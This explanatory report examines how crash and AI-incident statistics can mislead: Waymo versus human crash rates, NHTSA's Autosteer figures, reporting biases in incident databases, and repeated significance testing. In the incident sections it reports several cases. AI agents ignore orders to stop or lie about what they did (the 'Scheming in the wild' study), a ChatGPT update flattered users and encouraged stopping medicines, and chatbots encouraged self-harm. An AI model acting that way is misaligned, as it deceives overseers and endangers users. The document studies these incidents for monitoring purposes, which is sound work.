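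| Reporting threshold | Companies had to report almost any contact, while people generally have to tell the police only about injuries or damage above about $1,000, and often don't |

The last row matters a great deal for Waymo because 43% of the collisions it has reported to NHTSA changed the vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour, and few people would call the police about such a minor collision.

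### How IIHS made the counts comparable

Companies filed 1,692 records under the Standing General Order for July 2021 to December 2024. Many described the same event, because companies update their reports and sometimes two companies have to report the same crash. General Motors, for instance, filed duplicates for Cruise, the robotaxi company it owned. Removing the duplicates left Teoh and colleagues with 977 incidents. They then dropped 239 that happened off public roads, weren't crashes, or occurred while a person was driving. They also dropped two that had no usable description, which left 736.

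The three researchers then read the company's description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. If an airbag had gone off, the answer was always yes. Otherwise they considered the kind of impact, the damage, any injuries and the likely reason for a tow. At least two had to agree, and they discussed the cases where they didn't. They answered yes for 80 crashes, maybe for 79 and no for 577. Counting the maybes, 22% were possibly police-reportable, including 89 Waymo crashes, 64 of them with nobody at the wheel.

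The researchers calculated the human crash rate from police-reported crashes in Arizona, California and Texas, and from the Federal Highway Administration's mileage estimates for the urban areas around Waymo's four cities. They left out freeways. Human drivers had about 900,000 crashes in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million miles. Waymo had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% or 4% higher, depending on rounding, but that rate is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles.

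The difference in where Waymo and human drivers drove has little effect on the combined figure. Waymo did 56% of its driving in Phoenix, compared with 43% for human drivers, so the figure could have the same flaw as the highway example. But weighting the human rates by Waymo's mix of cities lowers the human average from 4.06 to 3.84, which changes the reduction from 68% to 67%.

The choice of which crashes to count makes far more difference, as four ways of counting the same driverless Waymo miles show.

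| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those left after IIHS cleaned the data | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Those IIHS judged reportable or maybe reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Those IIHS judged clearly reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| Of the 64, those in which the Waymo was or may have been the main contributor | 10 | 0.20 | 95% lower |

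The first row is unfair to Waymo because it compares every crash Waymo reported, however minor, with only the human crashes that reached the police. The last row favors Waymo because the human rate includes crashes that somebody else caused. Fault is also hard to judge from a written description. If a car brakes for no good reason and gets hit from behind, the description can make the other driver seem at fault.

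### How far the IIHS result could be wrong

Teoh and colleagues say the subjectivity of their coding is perhaps the study's main limitation. But the coding would have to be very wrong to erase the difference between Waymo and human drivers. Human drivers would have had 203 police-reported crashes over the distance Waymo drove, so Waymo would match them only if 139 of the 308 Waymo crashes that the researchers ruled out were in fact reportable.

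A smaller error is quite possible. As a check, the researchers looked for signs of police involvement in the federal data. They found them in 68% of the crashes coded yes, 42% of those coded maybe and 16% of those coded no, and concluded that their count was, if anything, too high. But the last group is so large that these percentages imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 they had counted as possibly reportable. If the same percentages hold for Waymo's driverless crashes, about 83 of them involved the police, and Waymo's rate would be 59% below the human rate instead of 68%. The 59% figure could understate the difference, since the police may be more likely to get involved in a robotaxi crash than in an ordinary one.

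Several other differences remain because nobody publishes mileage in enough detail to remove them:

- The human figures cover all hours of the day and all types of vehicle, although passenger vehicles account for over 90% of urban miles.
- They also cover wider areas than Waymo served. The San Francisco figures include Oakland and other surrounding places. If the city's own streets have more crashes per mile than the suburbs, which seems likely, the 35% reduction there is an underestimate.
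- Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' (the limit was unknown for another 24%). Slower streets probably make injuries less likely whoever is driving.
- Arizona requires a police report for damage above $300, while the other two states set the threshold at $1,000. More of the minor human crashes therefore count in Phoenix, and this may be part of the reason it shows the largest reduction.

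Injury rates also depend on how many people are in the cars. Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but 31 of its 64 crashes involved a car with nobody in it. Of those 31, 25 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes with people on board. A regulator assessing how well the software drives should not credit it with injuries avoided because a car was empty, though a city that wants fewer injuries may reasonably count them as a benefit, unless empty robotaxis add to the traffic.

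The study also provides little evidence about specific faults. It includes only three Waymo crashes with cyclists, which is a rate 19% above the human one, but the interval runs from 62% lower to 269% higher. IIHS itself paid for the study. The results apply to one company's cars on the roads they used up to the end of 2024.

### Waymo's own study and the insurance claims

Waymo's researchers avoided reading narratives by counting only the more serious outcomes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025) covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. It compares rates of crashes in which someone reported an injury, an airbag went off, or police would suspect a serious injury. The human rates are for the same vehicle types, road types and places, which is a closer match than IIHS attempted.

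Waymo's rates were significantly lower for all three outcomes. The largest difference was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes (interval 87% to 99%). Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly rarer. Waymo was not significantly worse in any of eleven crash types, but this is weak evidence for the rarest types, where a moderately higher rate might not produce enough crashes to be significant.

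Counting only more severe crashes reduces the problem of unreported crashes but doesn't remove it. About a third of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police, according to a federal estimate that Teoh and colleagues cite. Waymo's researchers have sometimes added an estimate of these missing crashes to the human count. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the unreported crashes resemble the minor ones that Waymo has to report. Waymo's empty cars also affect the injury comparison.

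The two studies are not fully independent. Waymo conducted one of them, and both use the crash reports it filed and the mileage it published. An error in the mileage would affect both, but Waymo would have had to overstate its distance more than threefold for that error to explain the whole IIHS result.

Insurance claims don't depend on police reports. Di Lillo and colleagues used liability claims in a study that Waymo published in 2024, the source of the 92% reduction in injury claims over 25.3 million miles mentioned earlier. They also found 88% fewer property damage claims, according to Jang's paper on insurance pricing. Against a second baseline of recent cars with driver-assistance features, the reductions were 90% for injuries and 86% for property damage. These figures imply that people in newer cars had roughly 15% to 20% fewer claims than drivers in general, so vehicle age can explain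 only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

Liability claims mostly come from crashes that the insured driver may have caused, so this method treats fault in roughly the same way for Waymo and human drivers. But Waymo had only two injury claims, so the 95% interval for the reduction is wide, from 71% to 99%. People may also be more willing to claim against a subsidiary of Alphabet than against a neighbour, or Waymo may settle some cases before they become claims. These effects would bias the result in opposite directions, and we can't tell from the claim counts alone how large either one is.

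### Comparing crashes without mileage

All of these methods depend on mileage, which limits them to Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) does not need mileage because it compares the types of crashes that automated systems and human drivers have, rather than their crash rates. It uses a language model to read the crash narratives from every company that files under the Standing General Order, sorts the crashes by type, and compares the mix with a national sample of police-reported crashes. Of the 2,450 incidents, 828 fall in 2021 to 2024, the years the human sample covers.

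Two differences appeared under every definition Jang tried. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path make up 0.23 to 0.46 times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones, and single-vehicle crashes make up 0.19 to 0.56 times as large a share. In rear-end collisions that met a minimum level of severity, automated cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit, a ratio of 0.12, compared with 1 for human drivers. Excluding Waymo, the ratio was still about 0.14, though the interval runs from 0 to 0.45.

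A lower share of single-vehicle crashes doesn't show whether automated cars crash less than human drivers. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 20 of them single-vehicle. Over the same distance, one automated fleet has 50 crashes, 5 of them single-vehicle, and another has 200, 20 of them single-vehicle. The single-vehicle share is 10% for both fleets, half the human share of 20%, even though the first fleet has half as many crashes as human drivers and the second has twice as many.

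The method is more useful for finding traps in the data. Jang, who worked alone and declares no funder, found several that also affect studies of crash rates:

- Waymo and Cruise describe a car with no driver differently in their reports. An analyst who selects the cars whose operator type is "none" gets 456 crashes for 2021 to 2024, and 455 of them are Waymo's.
- In 791 crashes only the automated car needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle did. Operators often collect a car that can't resume driving itself, however slight the damage. If any tow makes a crash serious, backing crashes look ten times as common among automated cars as among human drivers. If only a tow of the other vehicle counts, no backing crashes are left.
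- Empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in severity. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones, but the driverless figure rises to 44% for cars with passengers.

Another weakness is that the companies write the narratives. In 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, the language model identified it as such in only seven. Nearly 18% of the crashes with a deployed airbag had a narrative that didn't mention it. IIHS researchers avoided this gap by looking up airbags in a separate field, but they relied on the narratives for most other details. Using a written version of the IIHS question, Jang's model classified 27% of nearly the same set of crashes as reportable or maybe reportable, compared with the researchers' 22%. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its reduction would shrink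 from 68% to about 61%, close to the figure implied by police involvement.

Researchers can also compare crash risk without mileage by matching crashes on their circumstances. Jang describes a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding that used this method on 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assistance vehicles. In most circumstances, these vehicles were less likely to crash than human-driven ones, but at dawn or dusk they were about five times as likely to crash. Because the sample mixes cars that drive themselves with cars that a person must supervise, it doesn't establish which kind accounts for the higher risk at dawn and dusk.

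### The Autosteer claim

NHTSA once published a crash-rate comparison that depended on missing mileage data. In January 2017 it closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while a person supervises. It reported that Teslas' crash rate "dropped by almost 40 percent" after the cars received Autosteer, the steering component of Autopilot. According to Electrek, the rate fell from 1.3 to 0.8 crashes per million miles, counting only crashes that set off an airbag. NHTSA did not publish the crash or mileage totals behind these rates.

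Quality Control Systems Corp., a statistics firm in Maryland, asked for the data, sued when NHTSA did not hand them over, and received them in November 2018, nearly two years after the announcement. Its 2019 report, *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System*, traces the 40% fall to the way NHTSA handled gaps in the mileage. NHTSA had asked Tesla for each car's mileage when it received Autosteer. Tesla apparently supplied the last reading before that moment and the next one after it. For many cars these readings were far apart, or one or both were missing, and NHTSA counted miles as zero if it couldn't assign them to the period before or after Autosteer.

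| Cars in NHTSA's data | Airbag crashes and miles before Autosteer | Airbag crashes and miles after Autosteer |
|---|---|---|
| 5,714 with an exact reading at installation | 32 in 42.0 million | 64 in 52.8 million |
| 8,881 with a gap between the two readings | 36 in 22.7 million | 45 in 63.2 million |
| 14,260 with only the later reading | 15 in 0 | 46 in 78.4 million |
| 14,791 with neither reading | 3 in 0 | 32 in 41.5 million |
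| All 43,781 cars, including a few that fit no group | 86 in 64.8 million | 192 in 235.9 million |

The third and fourth groups add 18 crashes but no miles to the "before" column, which inflates the earlier rate. The second group leaves out about 59 million miles driven between the readings. The crash rate in that group rose by 61% if the cars drove all of those miles before they had Autosteer, and fell by 77% if they drove them all afterwards. The data are not enough to tell which is closer to the truth.

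In the first group, the only one with complete mileage, the rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. That is weak evidence that Autosteer made the cars more dangerous. The group contains only 13% of the cars, and with 32 crashes before Autosteer and 64 after, the 95% interval runs from a rise of about 4% to one of more than 140%. The data also exclude cars destroyed in crashes before they could receive Autosteer, which would make the earlier rate look too low. On the other hand, Teslas gained automatic emergency braking before Autosteer, so some of the earlier miles lacked its protection, which would make the earlier rate look too high. The firm, which reports no outside funding and no stake in Tesla or its competitors, does not vouch for the data. In its statistical model, cars that had driven farther were less likely to have had an airbag crash, which suggests an error in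 the records.

Even with perfect mileage data, NHTSA's crash rates would not have shown whether using Autosteer reduced crashes, which was the question most readers had. The rates covered all driving before and after installation, whether or not Autosteer was on. The firm suggests a better comparison, with Teslas of the same models and years that never had Autopilot, but NHTSA had asked Tesla only about cars that had it.

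By May 2018 NHTSA was calling its assessment "cursory". When the reanalysis came out, the agency told Autocar that it was reviewing the work "with interest". One observer quoted by Insurance Journal (2019) attributed the mistake to an overworked agency whose "back of the envelope calculation" had acquired more significance than anyone intended. This charitable explanation may well be right, but the missing miles would have been much easier to find if NHTSA had published the counts with the percentage.

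### Systems without published mileage

Tesla now makes larger claims for Autopilot's successor, Full Self-Driving (FSD), which still requires human supervision. Its executives have said that cars using FSD are ten times safer than human drivers, while the figure on its website is seven. Reuters found that Tesla had compared its own cars' rate of crashes in which airbags deployed with a national rate for crashes in which a vehicle needed a tow. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, used airbag crashes for both rates, the tenfold advantage fell to about threefold.

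Most of the mismatches described above also affect the remaining threefold difference. Teslas are much newer than the average car, and people use FSD mostly on highways. Tesla counts a crash only if FSD was on within the five seconds before the crash, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Drivers can also take over when a situation looks difficult, in which case the hardest miles count as human ones. For the earlier system, the Highway Loss Data Institute found a much smaller effect in insurance data, with 13% fewer collision claims for cars with Autopilot enabled and no significant change in injury or liability claims.

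These figures reflect the driver and the software together, and no adjustment could isolate the software's part, because the driver may have prevented many crashes that the system would have caused. A fair comparison could show whether people drive more safely with FSD than without it, but not how safely the car would drive with nobody watching, which a regulator has to judge before allowing a driverless service.

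The Standing General Order can't fill the gap because it collects no mileage. In a letter to NHTSA (Senator Markey's office, 2026), Senators Markey and Richard Blumenthal add that Tesla regularly redacts crash details, and that its automatic count may miss crashes severe enough to destroy a car's communications. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for finding defects, not as a basis for comparing companies, and the order can help find defects without mileage data.

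A regulator who knows an operator's crash count but not its mileage can calculate how many miles human drivers would typically travel before having that many crashes. IIHS found 32 possibly police-reportable crashes of driverless Cruise cars in San Francisco. At the human rate of 2.40 per million miles, people would have that many in about 13 million miles. If Cruise's cars drove less than that in the city without a driver, their crash rate was higher than the human rate, at least by the IIHS method. The regulator can then ask the company whether its cars have driven that far.

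Comparing the severity of companies' crashes is more likely to mislead. IIHS judged 35% of Cruise's crashes possibly reportable, compared with 18% of Waymo's. Cruise may have had worse crashes, or it may have reported fewer trivial ones, in which case the two companies' cars could be equally safe. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every operator to report mileage by month and location, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately.

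## How missing and uneven reports distort incident data

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a man that he can stop taking his heart medicine, and a week later he is in hospital. The regulator may never hear about it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six stages that an event must get through before it appears in a public incident database. The table compares the man's case with an injury in a robotaxi crash at each stage. The percentages are hypothetical, and each is the share of events reaching a stage that get through it.

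| Stage | What has to happen in the chatbot case | Chatbot advice | Robotaxi injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices that the man fell ill because he stopped his medicine | 60% | 99% |
| Attribution | Someone connects his decision with the chatbot | 20% | 95% |
| Recording | A record of the conversation survives | 70% | 98% |
| Disclosure | Someone who has the record reports it | 10% | 90% |
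| Capture | The database picks up the report | 40% | 95% |
| Scope | The event fits the database's definition of an incident | 80% | 100% |
| All six stages | | 0.27% | 79% |

The shares of events that get through each stage multiply, so the database would hold about 3 of every 1,000 chatbot cases and 788 of every 1,000 robotaxi injuries. If it listed equal numbers of both, the actual chatbot cases would be nearly 300 times as common as the actual robotaxi injuries. Even if 80% of events got through each stage, only 26% would get through all six. The bottom row is the reporting fraction for a regulator that relies on the database, which is the share of actual incidents that reach the regulator.

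### Which harms get counted

Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to pick up sudden, dramatic harms that clearly involve AI and affect English speakers with the means to complain. Examples are a fatal robotaxi crash and a shocking chatbot answer that goes viral. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country will probably never appear in them. No single applicant can see the pattern, no journalist writes about it, and the lender may replace the model before anyone identifies the problem.

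The people who run and supply a database also shape it. Of the 5,866 submissions to the AI Incident Database, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, most of whom seem to submit articles they happen to come across. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that such databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. It reports that OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. That could reflect OpenAI's products, its huge number of users or press attention, and the count can't separate these explanations.

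*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,331 reported incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD's incident monitor. Sexualisation was the most commonly reported specific harm to individual children, with 316 cases. The researchers caution that this doesn't show that it is more common than emotional dependence on a chatbot, which builds up in private and rarely produces an event that anyone could report.

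Social media has a different bias, toward faults that many people notice. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, endorse conspiracy theories and encourage some people to stop taking their medicines. Many users complained online, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) points out that this problem was well suited to going viral. It seemed to affect everyone, and anyone could produce a funny or alarming example. A fault that affects only a few patients with one disease would be much less likely to spread.

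Incident reports can capture only a tiny fraction of events. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that in about 4 million conversations in 2025, a chatbot encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for that year, and only six described individual people. The estimate is rough and may be too high, because it applies OpenAI's figures to every chatbot and takes the share of bad answers from tests on especially difficult conversations. Most of the 4 million conversations also presumably didn't lead to physical injury, and the cases that reach the news usually involve one.

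### Why reports can rise when harm does not

If doctors started asking patients about chatbots, the attribution rate in the table might rise from 20% to 40%. The number of chatbot cases in the database would then double, even though the number of people harmed had not increased.

Publicity about an investigation can increase reports even when incidents haven't increased. Suppose a system has 1,000 incidents a year and 2% of them reach the regulator. If news of an investigation raises that share to 6%, reports go from 20 to 60 a year, and people may also report much older incidents. The extra reports can help investigators find a fault, but they aren't evidence that the system has become more dangerous. Sorting reports by the date of the incident instead of the date of the report helps distinguish a rise in reporting from a rise in incidents, but it makes recent months look too safe because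 some reports about them haven't arrived yet.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) describes a model that corrects for reporting delays and uses Google Trends to measure public attention, so it can separate a rise in risk from a rise in interest. This is sensible, but people also search more when a product is hurting them, so correcting for attention could hide part of a real rise in risk from the regulator.

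A new reporting duty produces an even sharper jump in reported incidents. NHTSA's crash reports from automated vehicles begin in mid-2021 because the Standing General Order took effect then, so a chart starting in 2020 would appear to show a sudden surge in crashes.

A company's own decisions can also change the numbers. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) used companies' moderation figures to help track AI incidents, but had to exclude OpenAI's bulk removal of links to shared chats. OpenAI removed the links when it dropped a feature that made those chats discoverable, and the removals would have made up more than 80% of the actions it took on its own initiative in 2024. Trout and colleagues also note that companies that spend more on detection find more violations.

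Duplicates also create false growth in incident counts. The OECD's monitor groups news articles automatically, but only within four-day windows, so a later article about the same event may count as a new incident. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases of chatbots and self-harm, they found 77 matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

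*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study of posts on X, is affected by several of these difficulties. The researchers collected 3.4 million posts and looked for screenshots and shared conversations in which an AI system seemed to work against its user, for example by ignoring orders to stop or lying about what it had done. One language model discarded most of the posts, and a second scored the remaining 183,420 for the strength of their evidence. This left 895 credible reports, or 698 incidents after the researchers merged duplicates. They counted 65 incidents in the first month, which began in October 2025, and 319 in the last, which ended in March 2026.

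The 4.9-fold increase in reported incidents is far too large to be chance. Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked whether people were just talking more about AI misbehaviour. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold, so general interest probably explains only part of the increase. But users may also have become better at posting the kind of screenshot that earns a high score, and several popular AI agents came out during those months. If people used agents five times as much at the end as at the beginning, the number of incidents per use didn't rise at all. The researchers list wider use and changes in reporting among the possible explanations, but posts on X don't show how much people used the agents, so they can't settle whether incidents became more frequent per use.

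### What incomplete reports can still show

One authentic report proves that a failure can happen, however many others are missing. The number of reports, excluding duplicates and mistaken ones, is also a minimum for the true number of incidents.

Trends can be informative too. If 5% of incidents reach the regulator in both of two years, and reports double, then incidents have doubled. The regulator can infer this without knowing the percentage, as long as it hasn't changed much. To tell whether the system has become more harmful, it also needs to know how exposure has changed. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots gave harmful responses about suicide and self-harm in 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, a 1.7-fold increase. Over the same period, conversations in which people sought support on the subject tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the harm per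 conversation fell by about 45%. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two to 12. A regulator that looked only at the database would have seen a sixfold increase and might have concluded that chatbots were getting worse.

This conclusion could be wrong because the estimates are uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues ran simulations that allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm figures and 1.5 in the exposure figures. Harm per conversation fell while use grew in 59% of the simulations, and both rose in 10%. In the other 32%, the direction was too close to call.

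Trout and colleagues made a similar comparison for frontier AI as a whole. Their index of incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while their index of usage grew more than fourfold each year, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80%. A decline in reporting could explain this only if the share of incidents reported had dropped to about a fifth of its earlier level within two years. That isn't impossible, since journalists lose interest in failures that become routine, and Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting is growing. Their incident index also mixes actual harms with lawsuits and misuse that companies stopped, so it is better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

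### Comparing groups of people who use the same system

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to draw conclusions about harm without knowing what fraction of incidents are reported. The method looks for groups that a system harms more than others, such as older applicants to a bank that uses an algorithm to decide on loans. The regulator needs to know what share of all applicants each group makes up, but not how many incidents there were.

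Suppose a group makes up 10% of applicants but files 17.5% of the reports, so it is overrepresented by a factor of 1.75. Either the system harms its members more often, or they report more readily. To separate these explanations, Dai and colleagues define the report-to-incidence ratio, ρ, as the number of reports divided by the number of actual incidents. Unlike the reporting fraction, ρ includes mistaken reports, so it can be greater than 1.

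The proof takes three steps. By Bayes' rule, a group's share of reports divided by its share of applicants equals its reporting rate divided by everyone's reporting rate. A reporting rate is the rate of harm multiplied by ρ. So, if RR is the group's relative risk, with the average applicant as the baseline,

overrepresentation = RR × (ρ for the group / ρ for everyone)

Now suppose that the ratio in brackets is at most b, and that the overrepresentation is at least β. Then

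RR ≥ β / b

If no group's reporting rate ρ is more than 25% above the average, b is 1.25. A group overrepresented in the reports by a factor of 1.75 then has a relative risk of at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4, so the system harms its members at least 40% more often than average.

Choosing b is difficult because nobody can work it out from the reports alone. If one group might report twice as readily as the average, the same data imply only that its relative risk is at least 0.875, which is no evidence of extra harm.

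Dai and colleagues tried the method on real US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and went through the reports in the order they arrived, using tests designed for repeated checking (see the next section). Men aged 18 to 29 were the first group to trigger an alarm in every version. The alarm came after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the test and the threshold, which would have been between February 22 and April 20, 2021.

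For the vaccine, Dai and colleagues assumed that no group files mistaken reports at more than twice the overall reporting rate, so they chose a threshold of at least 2. If that assumption is right, mistaken reports alone can't explain why a group exceeds the threshold. The result is encouraging, but they already knew which side effect to look for. Even without a vaccine, young men get myocarditis more often than most people, so their overrepresentation doesn't by itself prove that the vaccine caused it.

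Dai and colleagues' second test used data on 183,000 applicants to three large US mortgage lenders in 2019. They counted a refusal as harm if the applicant's debts were low relative to their income. Nobody had collected complaints, so they simulated them in three ways: applicants with healthy finances complained most, everyone who was refused complained, or applicants with the weakest finances complained most. They then compared each alarm with the lenders' actual decisions. In nearly every case, the first of the 115 groups to trigger an alarm had a true relative risk of about 1.5 to 2.

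When the applicants with the weakest finances complained most, alarms came sooner but tended to identify groups that had suffered less harm. One group's ρ was then 2.7 times the average, while the thresholds allowed for a b of at most 1.5, so the guarantee no longer held for every group. A higher threshold gives more protection but delays the alarm. One test needed about 400 to 640 reports to raise an alarm at a threshold of 1.2, and about 4,600 to 16,400 at 1.8.

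### How drug regulators compare reports

Drug regulators often don't know how many people took a drug, but they can compare the share of its reports that concern a particular reaction with the share for other drugs. Suppose 20 of the 200 reports about a drug (10%) concern liver damage, compared with 200 of the 10,000 reports about all other drugs (2%). The proportional reporting ratio is 10% divided by 2%, or 5. Under one widely used rule, a drug and a reaction are worth a closer look if at least three reports mention both, the ratio is at least 2, and a chi-squared test suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation.

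The ratio has a real advantage. If doctors report only a twentieth of the reactions to one drug and a fifth of the reactions to another, the mix of reports is the same as if they had reported everything, as long as they neglect all reactions equally. Statisticians call methods of this kind disproportionality analysis. They can mislead in several ways:

- If the manufacturer cures half of the drug's other side effects, and 100 of the 180 other reports disappear, liver damage rises to 20% of the total and the ratio doubles to 10. The drug has become safer.
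- A drug that causes every reaction ten times as often as other drugs has an ordinary mix of reports and a ratio of 1.
- If one notorious drug in the comparison group adds 1,000 reports of liver damage, the background share rises from 2% to 11%, and the first drug's ratio falls below 1. Its danger is now hidden.
- A news story about the drug and liver damage makes doctors report that combination more often than others.
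- Patients who take antidepressants have a higher risk of suicide to begin with, so reports of suicide will be common even if the drug reduces the risk.

The last problem would be serious for AI. Self-harm will make up a larger share of reports about a companion chatbot than of reports about a coding assistant, partly because of who uses the chatbot and what they talk about. A regulator can use the ratio to decide which reports to read first, but can't calculate an incident rate from it.

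### How much bias a conclusion can survive

A regulator that doesn't know what fraction of incidents is reported can estimate the true number for every fraction it considers plausible. Suppose it tolerates 10 incidents per million sessions with an AI agent, and it has 12 genuine reports from 1 million sessions. It believes it receives reports of between 5% and 60% of incidents. The true number is then between 12 / 0.6 = 20 and 12 / 0.05 = 240. The 12 reports are also subject to chance, and the exact 95% interval for a count of 12 runs from 6.2 to 21. Combining both uncertainties gives a range from about 10.3 to 420. Even the lowest value is just above the tolerated rate, so the regulator can act without knowing how many reports are missing.

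Missing reports can only make the count of incidents lower than the true number. A regulator can therefore sometimes prove from reports alone that a system exceeds a tolerated rate, but can rarely prove that it stays below that rate.

Comparisons between systems are more fragile because the share of incidents reported is unknown for both. Suppose one agent has six times the reported incident rate of another. If between 20% and 80% of each agent's incidents are reported, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.5 to 24, and the first agent is more dangerous anywhere in that range. If the reported share could be as low as 10%, the range is 0.75 to 48, and the first agent might be the safer one. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) suggests bounds of this general kind, developed by the economist Charles Manski, for studies that use AI incident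 databases. The bounds widen as the unreported share grows.

Srivastava and Sah also suggest the E-value, which measures how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain away a relative risk. For a relative risk RR above 1, it is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The fleet with two fatal crashes in 20 million miles had an observed relative risk of 9.2, so its E-value is 9.2 + √(9.2 × 8.2), or about 18. Night driving, for example, could explain the whole difference only if it were at least 18 times as common in the fleet's mileage as in human drivers' and also made a fatal crash at least 18 times as likely, which is hardly credible. But the lower end of the 95% interval for the relative risk was 1.1, which has an E-value of only 1.4, so a modest difference in night driving could make the evidence against the fleet inconclusive.

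The E-value is the wrong tool for judging whether missing reports could explain a difference in incident rates. If one company reports three times as large a share of its incidents as another, two equally dangerous systems would show a relative risk of 3. The E-value for that relative risk is 5.4, which makes the result look more robust to missing reports than it is.

### The candour problem

Suppose two companies each run AI agents for 10 million hours. Company A's agents cause 50 incidents and company B's cause 200. Company A searches its logs, makes it easy for customers to complain and reports 80% of its incidents. Company B hardly looks for incidents and reports 10% of them. The regulator receives 40 reports from A and 20 from B, so A appears twice as dangerous as B, although its true incident rate is a quarter of B's.

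A standard significance test would make the regulator more confident in the wrong answer, because a gap as large as 40 to 20 would occur by chance only about 1% of the time if the two companies had the same reporting rate. More hours of use would increase that confidence further.

Public databases can't correct the comparison because, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out, they contain only what someone has published or volunteered. Developers and deployers can collect much fuller data on their own systems, but they have the most to lose from publishing it. Automated driving already has a mild version of this problem. Outsiders can calculate and criticise Waymo's crash rate because it publishes its driverless mileage city by city, but they can't do this for an operator that doesn't publish its mileage.

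A regulator that investigates whichever company files the most reports will investigate A and not B, unless its rules allow for differences in candour (a later section discusses how they could). A's managers would then have a good reason to search their logs less carefully the next year, and the regulator would probably take the drop in reports as a sign that A's agents had become safer.

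## Testing for danger repeatedly as reports arrive

Reports come in one at a time, and a regulator will want to check after each one whether the system now looks too dangerous. An ordinary 5% test doesn't work for this, because it has a 5% chance of a false alarm only if the regulator runs it once, at a time chosen in advance. Each further run raises the overall chance of a false alarm.

Suppose a fleet is exactly as safe as human drivers, and the regulator runs a test at the 5% level after every incident. Under the Poisson model, the chance of at least one false alarm is 5% after the first incident, 8.6% after two and 14.5% after five. It rises by less than five points each time because each test reuses the earlier incidents, but it never falls, because a quiet month doesn't undo an earlier alarm. Pocock's *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978) gives 25% after 20 tests,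 37% after 100 and 53% after 1,000 in a similar calculation for clinical trials. Ramdas and Wang point out in *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) that in most such situations a false alarm is eventually certain.

Particle physicists claim a discovery only if chance would produce the result less than once in 3.5 million tries. With a threshold that strict, repeated checking adds little to the risk of a false alarm, according to *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026). But a safety regulator can't wait for evidence that strong.

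### Clusters and the choice of test

Suppose 12 incidents fall at random over a year. The chance that four or more of them fall in March is 1.4%, so a regulator who already had a reason to watch March could take four incidents that month seriously. The chance that four or more fall in at least one month is about one in six. If the regulator counts any 30-day stretch, not just calendar months, that chance more than doubles.

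A regulator who notices four crashes in March and then tests whether March was unusual is using the same crashes both to choose the test and as the data for it. Crashes clustered in one city, in the rain, at dusk or after a software release would have looked just as striking.

Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. In the 1960s, they searched for new particles by looking for bumps in graphs of their data. Grosso and colleagues recount a 1968 survey, which estimated that physicists were producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. With that many, chance alone would make several a year look like strong evidence of a new particle. One physicist wrote a program that hid a researcher's real graph among a hundred random ones. The first researcher to use it picked out two of the random graphs as significant and dismissed his own. A regulator could run the same check on a worrying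 calendar or map of crashes.

An engineer who watches one fleet for one hazard runs one test, but the head of an agency that watches 50 systems for 20 hazards each is responsible for 1,000. At the 5% level, about 50 of those tests will raise a false alarm even if every system is fine.

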